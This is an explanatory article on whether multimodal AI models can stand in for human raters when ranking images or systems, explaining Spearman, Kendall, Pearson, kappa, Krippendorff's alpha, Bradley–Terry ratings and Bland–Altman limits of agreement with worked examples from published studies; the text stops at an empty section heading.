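# Can a multimodal model's rankings replace human rankings? Rank correlation, per-item agreement and what each hides

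## What it means for a model to rank in place of people

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images or video as well as text. Researchers and companies increasingly use such models in place of human raters to score, compare or rank things, often pictures and videos or the systems that generate them. This practice is appealing because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and it has spread beyond research. The company Excire ran a photography contest in which an AI judge picked the winners, according to PetaPixel's *These Contest-Winning Photos Were Picked By AI, Not a Person* (2025). In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini model in place of an artist who breeds 3D forms by choosing the best of each generation.

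Developers usually check a model judge against people before relying on it. They typically calculate a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of ratings rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators that work from several reference pictures, is typical. On a sample of 168 images, the scores of its GPT-5 judge correlated with human ratings at 0.78, and the human raters correlated with one another at 0.80.

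### An example: ranking memes

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, trained a model to write captions for memes. To evaluate the captions, they assembled six versions of the meme for each base image: one from their own method, three from rival methods, one that people had made and shared online, and one with the text removed. Gemini-2.5-pro then ranked the six.

To check the judge, Li and colleagues took five of these groups, 30 memes in all, and had nine people rank the six versions in each under the same written criteria. The Spearman rank correlation between Gemini's order and the human order averaged 0.72 over the five groups. The researchers took this as evidence that the judge was reliable. In Gemini's rankings, their method came second, behind the memes people had made.

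A figure of 0.72 is respectable, but it comes from five short lists, and including a version without text probably raises it. Six memes form fifteen pairs, and five of those pair a captioned meme with the blank one. If people rank the blank meme last, a model that does the same will agree with them on a third of the pairs without comparing any captions.

### Ranking pictures and ranking the systems that make them

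Gemini's lists were used in this study to rank both memes and their sources. Each list orders six memes, each from a different source. Averaging a source's position over many lists then gives a ranking of the sources, which is the ranking Li and colleagues cared about. Researchers often treat these two tasks as one, although a judge can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

When a model ranks individual pictures by how funny or beautiful they are, every verdict counts, because a single mistake can make the worse picture win a contest. When it ranks image generators by how well they do over many prompts, mistakes on single pictures can cancel out, as long as they do not favour one system. *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025) includes both kinds of ranking. People compared artworks two at a time, and the results gave each artwork a rating that determined its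 rank within one task. Averaging those ratings over all tasks gave a rating for each "artist", the source of the artworks.

In *WILDVISION*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a public website where users talked to two anonymous models about an image and voted for the better answer. They ranked more than 20 models by these votes. They also built an automatic ranking, in which GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 500 sample questions with those of one reference model. Although the two rankings were produced differently, their Spearman correlation was 0.94.

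Agreement was weaker on single votes. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4V predict how users had voted, and measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.34 when the options included ties and "both bad", and 0.56 on votes with a clear winner. These figures aren't directly comparable with the rank correlation of 0.94, which came from a different judge model, and user votes are an imperfect standard (experts matched them 72.5% of the time). Even so, the 0.94 doesn't measure agreement on single answers.

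The meme study has the opposite mismatch. It checked agreement on items, within groups of six, but its conclusion was about methods. An order of methods averaged over many memes would probably match people better than 0.72, unless Gemini consistently ranks one method's style higher than people do, which averaging over more memes would not correct.

### Scores, pairs and whole sets

A judge can evaluate items in three formats, which *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one item and returns a number, typically from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives two items and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In whole-set ranking, it orders all the candidates.

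Pointwise scoring requires the fewest judgments, since a thousand pictures need only a thousand scores. But judges tend to bunch their scores. Li and colleagues turned to ranking because the models they tried gave almost the same scores to good memes and memes without text. In a side experiment on image captions written to fit a personality, all 160 candidates received 4.0 on every criterion, but comparing captions from that experiment in pairs did produce preferences.

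Comparing items in pairs avoids the problem of the scale, but a set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 pictures make 120 pairs and 1,000 pictures make 499,500. Judges may also favour whichever item comes first. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), which ranks AI systems by the documents, videos and images they produce, runs every comparison in both orders to counter this.

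Ranking a whole set of images at once works poorly when the set is large. Chaudhari, Akula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM Augmented Reasoning for Interpretable Visual Perception Analysis*, considered this format for ordering pictures by visual complexity but rejected it, arguing that people cannot rank more than about five to nine images at a time and that a large set exceeds what a model can take as input. Banarse and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 up to 12 images in shuffled order, 20 times over. The model favoured the images that came early, and with 12 images it seemed to overlook some of the later ones. They tested six prompt layouts, and even with the best one the bias persisted for any number of images above two. They therefore split each generation of 16 forms into eight pairs and kept the winner of each.

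### The 2024 benchmark of the three formats

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of the formats for multimodal large language models (MLLMs). They collected 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction, for tasks from image captioning to mathematics and chart reading, and had six models write about 17,000 responses. Eleven models then judged those responses, and six of the paper's authors judged them independently to provide the human standard. Because the judges assessed written answers about images, the benchmark did not test whether a model can tell a good picture from a bad one.

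| Format | Measure of agreement with people | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | Pearson correlation (higher is better) | 0.490 | 0.304 |
| Pairs, ties allowed | Share of matching verdicts (higher is better) | 0.636 | 0.509 |
| Pairs, ties left out | Share of matching verdicts (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.615 |
| Whole set | Edit distance between the two orders (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 |

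Chen and colleagues concluded that the models were close to people on pairs and far from them on scores and whole sets. The table alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because its rows use different measures. Random guessing would get about 0.5 on pairs without ties, whereas random scores would have a correlation of about 0. A second test gives better evidence because it used a common scale. Human reviewers said whether they agreed with each judgment, and they agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings of whole sets. Some of that gap must come from the task itself, since a pair without ties has two possible outcomes and a set of four has 24 possible orders, which gives a reviewer more to disagree with.

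The models' answers also varied when the same query was repeated. Chen and colleagues ran each query six times and counted how often more than half of the replies were identical. For GPT-4V this held for 67.5% of pairs, 61.1% of scores and 41.8% of whole sets. Gemini's scores clustered around 4, with few 1s or 2s. When the prompt for a whole set included the sequence "ABCD" as an illustration, LLaVA, an open model, returned "ABCD" 88.2% of the time.

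GPT-4V is now several generations old, but the benchmark is still in use, and Park and colleagues tested their judge on it in 2026. The following sections report work from 2025 and 2026.

### From pairs to a ranking

Since pairs are the format that judges handle best, many studies collect verdicts on pairs and compute a ranking from them. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, then

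P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the strengths are equal, the exponent is 0 and the probability is one half. Suppose a judge compares the two systems on 100 prompts and prefers A's picture 75 times. The best-fitting strengths make the formula give 0.75, so a − b = ln 3, or about 1.10. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, which replaces e^(b − a) with 10^((b − a)/400). On that scale, A leads by about 191 points.

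With two systems, the formula adds nothing to the count of wins, but it becomes useful with a third. Suppose B also beats C 75 times out of 100. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even though A and C were never compared. A ranking can therefore leave out most of the possible pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranked 1,271 written arguments using a language model's verdicts on 13,952 of the roughly 807,000 possible pairs. The language model judged each pair three times, and the majority verdict counted.

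A program starts from a table of how often each system beat each of the others, and searches for the strengths that make those results most probable. A system that won every comparison would get an infinite strength, so *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* smooths the counts first. The basic model also doesn't account for some raters being more careful than others. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes a variant that estimates each rater's reliability along with each item's quality.

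Giving each system a single rating is a strong simplification, and real results do not always fit it. On the website of Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o was rated 1235 and GPT-4V 1132. By the formula, GPT-4o should have a 64% chance of beating GPT-4V, but it won 77% of their direct encounters. The treatment of ties may account for part of the difference, since the fit gives half of the ties to each side. But the ratings also draw on games against about 20 other models, and a system can do better against one opponent than its overall record suggests.

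Bradley–Terry strengths are also relative. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every prediction unchanged, so the ranking doesn't show whether the winner is good. *AUV-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models design user interfaces, reports both win rates and absolute scores. Some models won close to 80% of their pairwise comparisons, but the leading models' absolute scores, calibrated to human ratings, were between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5.

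### Same order, same verdicts, same scores

The claim that a model can stand in for people may therefore mean that it puts pictures or systems in the same overall order as people do, that it gives the same verdict as people on each item or pair, or that it gives the same scores, so that its 4 means the same as a human 4.

A model that gives the same scores as people also gives the same order and the same pairwise verdicts. The order and verdicts can also match when every score is wrong, as they would if a model added one point to each human score. Something similar happened in *How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026), in which six models rated the creativity of 992 AI-generated images. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.68. But all six models gave higher scores on average than people did. The human average was 2.39 on a scale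 of 1 to 5, and the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. Most of the models rarely or never gave a 1.

On 1,500 hand-drawn sketches the models erred in the opposite direction, with averages between 1.79 and 2.19 against a human average of 2.95, so subtracting a single constant would not correct the scores for both collections. Gemini 3 Flash again had a correlation of 0.68. On average, people scored the sketches higher than the AI images, while every model scored them lower. The human comparison is rough because different people rated the two collections under different procedures. Still, any of these models would likely have put the sketches at a disadvantage in a contest that mixed them with AI images, and the correlation for either collection does not show this.

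The opposite failure also occurs. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had models rate words for qualities such as concreteness while looking at an accompanying image. When the image was only noise, several models' ratings apparently stayed near the human scale but lost some of the order of the words. Small errors can change the order when many items have similar ratings.

A model can match the order of human ratings without matching the size of the differences or the individual verdicts, so a careful study measures each separately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* uses correlations for the order, average errors for the size of the differences, and kappa and percentage agreement for the individual verdicts. Most validations report only the correlation, and few state its limits as clearly as *GUI-GenBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated images of software interfaces.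 Its model scores correlated with the ratings of four experts at 0.97, averaged over five image generators. The paper warns that this does not prove that the model judges agree with the experts on absolute scores or catch every error in an interface.

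## Rank correlation: how it is computed and what it leaves out

Developers who compare a model judge with people usually report Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. All three coefficients run from −1 to 1, but they measure slightly different things, and summaries often mix them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, gives a median correlation with experts of 0.69 across 13 studies, ten using Pearson and three using Spearman.

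### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r works on the scores themselves. If people give picture i an average score of xᵢ and the judge gives it yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all pictures, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A picture increases the numerator when people and the judge both score it above average or both score it below average, and pictures further from the averages count for more. Dividing by the denominator rescales the sum so that r reaches 1 only when all the points lie on a rising straight line. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) labels an r of 0.80 or above "very strong", but uses r only as a first step, before a test based on Cohen's kappa.

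Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between a picture's human rank and its rank from the judge, the formula simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Squaring the differences makes large misplacements expensive. One picture four places out costs as much as 16 pictures that are each one place out.

Suppose people give four pictures average scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.9, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is identical, so rho is 1. Pearson's r is only 0.81, because the judge's scores are evenly spaced, while people scored three pictures almost the same and the fourth much higher.

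Kendall's tau starts from pairs. A pair of pictures is concordant if people and the judge put the same picture ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is therefore the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 0.6 means people and the judge agree on 80% of the pairs and disagree on 20%. Rho is harder to interpret. It also tends to be higher than tau for the same two rankings, so a study that reports a tau of 0.79 may have found as close a match as one that reports a rho of 0.90.

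Judges that score from 1 to 5 produce many ties, and a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for this:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, T₁ the number tied in the human scores and T₂ the number tied in the judge's scores. Suppose people rank four pictures without ties, and the judge gives a 3 to the picture they rank last and a 4 to each of the others. Three of the six pairs are concordant and three are ties. The plain formula gives 0.50, and tau-b is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71. That is fairly high for a judge that gives the top three pictures the same score, so it helps to report the number of ties beside tau-b.

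### Two judges with the same correlation

Suppose people rank eight pictures from 1, the best, to 8, the worst. Two judges then put the same pictures in order, starting with the one they consider best:

Judge A: 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

Judge B: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 7, 6

Each judge has reversed a run of three pictures. Each reversal puts two pictures off by two places, so Σd² is 4 + 4 = 8, and rho is 1 − 48/504, or 0.905. It also makes three of the 28 pairs discordant, so tau is (25 − 3)/28, or 0.786.

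Judges A and B have identical coefficients but suit different tasks, because rho and tau give mistakes at the top of a ranking the same weight as mistakes at the bottom. In a photo contest, judge A would give first prize to the people's third choice and put their favourite third, while judge B would get the top five places right. Judge A would be better for deleting the worst picture, because judge B would delete the people's sixth choice and keep their eighth. A developer who cares about winners therefore has to check the top places separately.

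### A constant offset

Adding an offset, such as one extra point on every score, leaves all three coefficients unchanged. But the offset matters when scores are compared with a fixed cutoff, for instance to reject every picture below 3.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both the average offset from human scores and the rank correlation for two small text judges. Qwen2.5-7B scored answers 9.5 points higher than people did on average, and LLaMA-3-8B scored them 23.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 25.7). Their Spearman correlations with human scores were 0.30 and 0.26, respectively. The two judges look about equally weak on correlation alone, although LLaMA-3-8B overestimates by more than twice as much as Qwen2.5-7B.

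An offset between the judge's scores and human scores can change a ranking if it differs between systems. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rescored a sample of work that participants had produced with the help of AI models. The judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the people did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that is only weak evidence that the offsets are equal. If the difference is real, the judge would reverse the order of a GPT system and a Claude system whenever people scored the Claude system higher by less than 0.18 points.

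Some coefficients do reflect a constant offset between raters. The intraclass correlation, which is common in medical research, has an absolute-agreement version that drops when one rater always scores lower, and a consistency version that ignores the difference. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, insist that researchers state which settings they used, because the result is otherwise impossible to interpret.

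### The size of the gaps

A judge can also stretch or shrink the distances between systems without changing their order. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) had Gemini-3-pro and three people score three models' answers to 280 questions about text, audio, video and images, using the same criteria and a scale from 0 to 5. The judge ranked the models in the same order as people did in all four media. They also report that its scores were typically 0.1 to 0.3 points below the human average, which they attribute to the judge grading badly justified answers more strictly. They conclude that it is reliable for comparing models, though its scores may need small corrections.

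The averages that they publish support the claim about order but not the claim about a steady offset. Subtracting the mean of the three human scores from the judge's score gives these differences:

| Medium | Gemini-2.5 | Phi-4 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Audio | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Video | +0.54 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Images | +0.19 | +0.02 | −0.37 |

The twelve differences between the judge's scores and people's scores average about zero. The judge scored Gemini-2.5 higher than people did in every medium, and mostly scored the other two models lower. Averaged over the four media, Gemini-2.5 led Phi-4 by 1.17 points with people and 1.54 with the judge, and subtracting a constant from all the judge's scores would not correct that. Gemini-2.5 was already first, so the extra points changed no ranks, but they could have if it had been a close second. The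 judge belongs to the same model family as Gemini-2.5, so it may be favouring it. This is hard to tell with only three models, because a judge that exaggerated all differences in quality would also raise the best model's scores and lower the others'.

Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, found a much larger distortion in a text judge. Asjad used a language model to refine decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a finished program and is hard to read. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the raw and refined versions from 1 to 5. As a check, one person who did not know the study's hypotheses rated 20 pairs of raw and refined code. On overall usefulness, the judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at a rho of 0.77, and the judge and the person both clearly preferred the refined code. The person's average ratings were 3.00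 for raw code and 4.25 for refined code, while the judge's were 1.30 and 4.75. The judge's gap of 3.45 was 2.8 times the person's gap of 1.25.

Most of the disagreement was about the raw code, which the human rater scored as passable and the judge scored as nearly useless. Asjad doesn't claim the rater was right. The rater was a volunteer with no experience of this kind of code, and when four of the pairs were repeated, only a quarter of the ratings were the same. But the judge's scores showed the larger gap on 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four criteria, so random error is an unlikely explanation. Asjad recommends calibrating judges on the size of an effect as well as on ranking. Anyone who relied on the rho of 0.77 would have accepted an improvement nearly three times as large as the one the human ratings support. Distances between systems on a leaderboard can be distorted in the same way.

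A model's rank correlation with humans can improve even as its ratings move further from theirs. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, models also rated about 2,100 words from 1 to 7 for how easily they evoke a mental image. When Qwen2.5-VL saw a photograph retrieved for each word, its rho with human ratings rose from 0.36 to 0.58. But its root mean square error, which measures the typical error and gives large errors extra weight, also rose, from 1.39 to 1.78 points. The photographs pushed its average rating from 0.39 points above the human average to 1.33 points above.

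InternVL3 showed the reverse pattern on words that are hard to picture. With an image of random noise instead of no image, its error on these words fell from 1.59 to 0.74 points, but its rho also fell, from 0.46 to −0.04. The noise lowered its ratings, which brought their average close to the human average. A developer who looked only at the error would have chosen the noise image.

### The range of quality in the set

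All three coefficients depend on which items are in the test. Suppose a judge ranks eight ordinary pictures at chance, getting 14 of the 28 pairs right, so tau is 0. Now suppose the test also includes four badly blurred pictures, which both people and the judge rank below all the others, and the judge orders these four at chance too. The blurred pictures add 32 concordant pairs with the ordinary pictures and six pairs among themselves, of which three are concordant. Tau rises to (49 − 17)/66, or 0.48, although the judge is no better at ranking ordinary pictures. Pooling items from categories of different average quality can raise a correlation in a similar way.

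Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, described the same effect in medicine. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using two meters. Pearson's r between the meters was 0.94 for everyone together, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. The correlation was lower within each group because the readings covered a narrower range. As Bland and Altman pointed out, it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in both groups than they do overall.

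*Real Images, Worse Judgments* reports that the model Gemma 3, given no image, ordered 2,082 words by concreteness with a rho of 0.80. Rho fell to 0.69 among the concrete words alone and to 0.41 among the abstract words. Part of the 0.80 therefore reflects the easy task of telling concrete words from abstract ones.

Asjad's four criteria follow the same pattern. The judge's rho with the human rater was 0.91 for the usefulness of comments, where the rater's scores for raw and refined code differed by 3.45 points. It was 0.84 for naming (a difference of 2.55), 0.77 for overall usefulness (1.25) and 0.37 for structure (0.60). The judge may be worse at assessing structure, but rho usually falls when the two versions differ less, even if the judge is just as accurate.

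A low correlation can therefore mean that the items differed too little to rank. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three text judges on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Rho with human scores was between 0.86 and 0.92 over all the pairs, but between 0.23 and 0.41 on the matching pairs when the prompts exposed the correct label. The judges may have anchored on the label, but people had given every matching pair a high score, which alone lowers rho. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same problem in a comparison where a judge and 16 experts all gave scores near the top of the scale.

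Researchers can also widen the range deliberately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) drew 300 texts for its human check from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. This is a sensible way to cover the scale with few texts, but the paper cautions that it raises the agreement figures above those for a random sample. A correlation is informative about a new use only if the new items vary about as much as the test items. A judge validated on a mix of good and terrible pictures may do much worse on a contest shortlist.

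### Few systems

When researchers rank systems, the sample size for the correlation is the number of systems, however many pictures each one produced. Nine systems form 36 pairs. If the judge's only error is to swap two neighbours, tau falls from 1 to (35 − 1)/36, or 0.944, and a second swap elsewhere lowers it to 0.889. A single swap would lower tau by 0.0004 with 100 systems and by 0.67 with three.

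Chance also has a larger effect when few systems are ranked. If two rankings of nine systems are unrelated, tau will still be 0.5 or more about 4% of the time. By the usual approximation, an r of 0.90 over nine systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 over 100 systems. Correlations of 0.90 for one judge and 0.95 for another, on the same nine systems, don't show that the second judge is better.

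The human ranking is also uncertain. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, note that even a metric that measured every system's true quality perfectly would not reach a correlation of 1, because the human averages come from a limited number of noisy judgments. They describe a translation competition in which human raters disagreed with most automatic metrics about which of two systems was better. When people evaluated the two systems again, the result agreed with those metrics. A swapped pair that lowers a judge's tau by 0.056 may therefore be one that the human ranking had in the wrong order.

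Shih and colleagues ranked three models, which can be placed in only six orders, so a random order would match the human one a sixth of the time. The judge's order matched the human one in all four media, which is unlikely to be luck, but the individual annotators did not always agree with one another. One scored Qwen-2.5 above Gemini-2.5 on audio, and another scored Qwen-2.5 above Phi-4 on video. In both cases, the average score gave the opposite order.

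Outliers make correlations on small sets of systems even less dependable. Wei and Jia note that one system with an extreme score can inflate Pearson's r almost arbitrarily. Rank correlation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If a judge's ranking of eight systems has a tau of 0 with the human ranking, adding a ninth system that both rank last raises tau to 0.22.

### Bland–Altman analysis

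Bland and Altman proposed a simple check that measures what correlation leaves out. It works on the differences between two sets of scores. For each item, subtract the human score from the judge's score, and then calculate the mean of these differences, d, and their standard deviation, s. The mean is the offset. The limits of agreement are

d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s

and about 95% of the differences should fall between them, if the differences roughly follow a normal distribution. The limits show how far apart the judge and people are likely to be on a single item, in points on the rating scale. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and Bland and Altman recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter.

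The mean difference between Bland and Altman's two breathing meters was only −2.1 litres per minute, so there was almost no offset. The standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, which put the limits of agreement at about −80 and +76. Although the correlation was 0.94, the meters could differ by 80 litres per minute on a single patient, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical purposes. The limits are themselves estimates, and with only 17 people, the 95% confidence interval for the lower one ran from −114 to −45.

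The second part of the method is a plot of each difference against the average of the two scores. If the judge has a constant offset, the points form a level band above or below zero. A band that slopes upwards suggests the judge stretches the scale, and a band that widens means the disagreement grows with the score. A single pair of limits is misleading in either case because the formula assumes a constant mean and a constant spread, according to *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*. The method is still standard in medicine, and 85% of the studies in that review used it.

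Plotting the differences between two raters' scores against the average of those scores helps avoid a misleading pattern. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compared human scores for bias with a judge's, level by level. People gave higher scores than the judge where the judge's were low, and slightly lower scores where the judge's were high. The paper describes the human scores as compressed, but some of this pattern would appear with any two raters who agree imperfectly. The items that a judge scores lowest include some that it underrated by chance, and people will tend to score those higher. This is why Bland and Altman warn against plotting the differences against either set of scores alone.

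Ratings from 1 to 5 are not an ideal fit for the method. Geijer and colleagues recommend the plot for continuous measurements and argue that averages of ordered categories are not meaningful, because the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Limits of agreement on such ratings are therefore a rough but useful guide.

*MC-SEARCH* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of statistic. In this benchmark, a model answers questions by searching text and images in several steps. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the answers on four criteria, and PhD-level computer scientists scored 100 of them on the same criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro had also produced those 100 answers.

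| Criterion | Pearson | Spearman | Mean difference | Limit of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.96 | +0.08 | 0.66 |
| Coverage of key entities | 0.94 | 0.87 | +0.12 | 0.93 |
| Coherence | 0.61 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| Alignment with the reference steps | 0.93 | 0.79 | +0.28 | 1.00 |

Coherence is by far the judge's weakest criterion by Pearson's r, but the differences place it among the best, with the smallest offset and limits almost as narrow as those for accuracy. Its r is probably low because most answers had similar coherence scores, so a few small disagreements were enough to lower it. Alignment has an r of 0.93 but the largest offset and the widest limits. Ning and colleagues don't say whether a plus sign means that the judge or the experts scored higher. If their limit is the distance from the mean difference, as in the formula above, about 95% of the differences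 on alignment lay between −0.72 and +1.27, so the judge and the experts could be more than a point apart on a single answer.

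## Agreement on single items: how it is computed and what it leaves out

Limits of agreement apply to scores, but many judges instead accept or reject a picture or choose the better of two. The simplest check on these verdicts is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict. When the items are pairs and the human choice counts as correct, researchers call this pairwise accuracy.

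How good a given agreement percentage is depends on how often a guess would match. On pairs without ties, a guess matches half the time. In *VisionQ* (2026), which asks judges to pick the output that best meets a stated visual criterion, chance is 32.2% and the strongest judge reaches 68.6%, which is 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A judge choosing between pairs without ties would need 77% accuracy to get equally far above chance on that scale.

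### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa makes this adjustment for chance:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If people accept a share p of the pictures and the judge accepts a share q, then pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose people and a judge assess 1,000 pictures and agree on 840 of them. If each accepts 900 pictures, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each accepts 500, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.68.

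| Share accepted | Both accept | Only people accept | Only the judge accepts | Both reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 420 | 80 | 80 | 420 | 0.68 |

The low kappa in the first row reflects a real weakness, since the judge caught only 20 of the 100 pictures that people rejected. A judge that accepted every picture would catch none of those 100 and have a kappa of 0, yet its percentage agreement would be higher, at 90%.

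But kappa also changes with the base rate, even when the judge's skill stays the same. Suppose a judge is right about 84% of the pictures that people accept and 84% of those they reject. Its kappa is 0.68 if people accept half of the pictures and 0.43 if they accept 90%. Kappas from test sets with different acceptance rates are therefore not comparable, and a study that publishes the four counts is more useful than one that publishes only kappa.

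Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem, because shuffling the two positions makes each side win about half the time. For *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) ran a public website where people compared 3D objects that AI models had built by writing code. Voters could choose either object, call a tie or reject both. Four Google models then judged 2,508 of the same pairs, once from pictures of the objects and once from the code alone.

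When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged from pictures, it and the voters both named a winner on 1,994 pairs, and they named the same one on 1,538 (77.1%). Voters picked the first object 47.8% of the time and the model picked it 49.4% of the time, so chance agreement was 0.500 and kappa was 0.54. When chance agreement is one half, kappa equals the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Kendall's tau treats pairs the same way. The four judges had kappas between 0.48 and 0.54 when judging from pictures, and between 0.25 and 0.35 when judging from code.

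### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings among the items. For the two sets of 1,000 pictures above, alpha is 0.11 and 0.68, the same as kappa.

Alpha is more flexible, however, because it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and lets researchers choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For verdicts, every mismatch usually counts as 1. For scores, a common choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

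Researchers can also treat repeated runs of one model as separate raters. Alpha then measures the model's self-consistency. A judge needs this but can have it without being accurate, since a model that gives the same ratings in every run has an alpha of 1 even if those ratings are wrong.

### Which way the errors lean

Suppose again that people accept 500 of 1,000 pictures. One judge wrongly rejects 80 pictures and wrongly accepts 80 others. A second judge makes no wrong rejections but wrongly accepts 160 pictures. Both agree with people 84% of the time and have a kappa of 0.68. Alpha is also nearly the same, at 0.68 for the first judge and 0.67 for the second. But the second judge is much worse for screening pictures before publication, because it lets through about a third of the pictures that people reject.

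Comparing how often each side answers yes reveals this kind of error. *AesCanvas* (2026) tests whether models can tell if an image suits its context. The correct answer is yes in 38.14% of the yes-or-no cases, but models built for aesthetic assessment answered yes in 59% to 77% of them. At least a fifth of their answers were therefore yes when the correct answer was no.

A model can match the human total and still disagree with people on single items, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether image generators tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. To choose a model as judge, they had experts label 2,400 generated images and calculated each candidate's kappa with those labels. For one group of images, the human labels gave a side-preference score of 90.3, where 0 means no preference for either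 side and 100 means always the same side. The score was 90.2 with InternVL3-8B's labels and 94.2 with Qwen3-VL-8B's.

InternVL3-8B looks almost perfect on that figure, but its kappa over all 2,400 images was 0.72, against 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its errors also showed up in other totals. When the order in the prompt contradicted the correct layout, the generators' accuracy was 9.2% according to the human labels, 12.5% according to Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.3% according to InternVL3-8B.

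### Close calls and obvious differences

Percentage agreement counts a mistake about two nearly identical pictures the same as a mistake about an excellent picture and a blurry one. *AesCode* (2026), a paper on generating code for visual designs, compares human choices with the order given by an automated visual score and breaks agreement down by how far apart the scores in each pair were.

| Gap between the two scores, as a share of the scale | Human agreement with the order |
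|---|---|
| Under 5% | 66.7% |
| 5% to 15% | 80.0% |
| 15% or more | 93.8% |

This metric's overall accuracy therefore depends on which pairs are in the test. It would be about 69% with nine close pairs for every wide one, and about 91% with nine wide pairs for every close one. Two judges' accuracies are comparable only if they are measured on the same pairs or on pairs of similar difficulty.

These gaps come from the metric's own scores, so they measure its confidence rather than how different the designs look to people. A model judge could be confident and wrong on a pair that every human rater finds easy. If several people have judged each pair, a developer can check for this by calculating accuracy separately on the pairs where all the raters agreed.

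### Scoring pictures one at a time or in pairs

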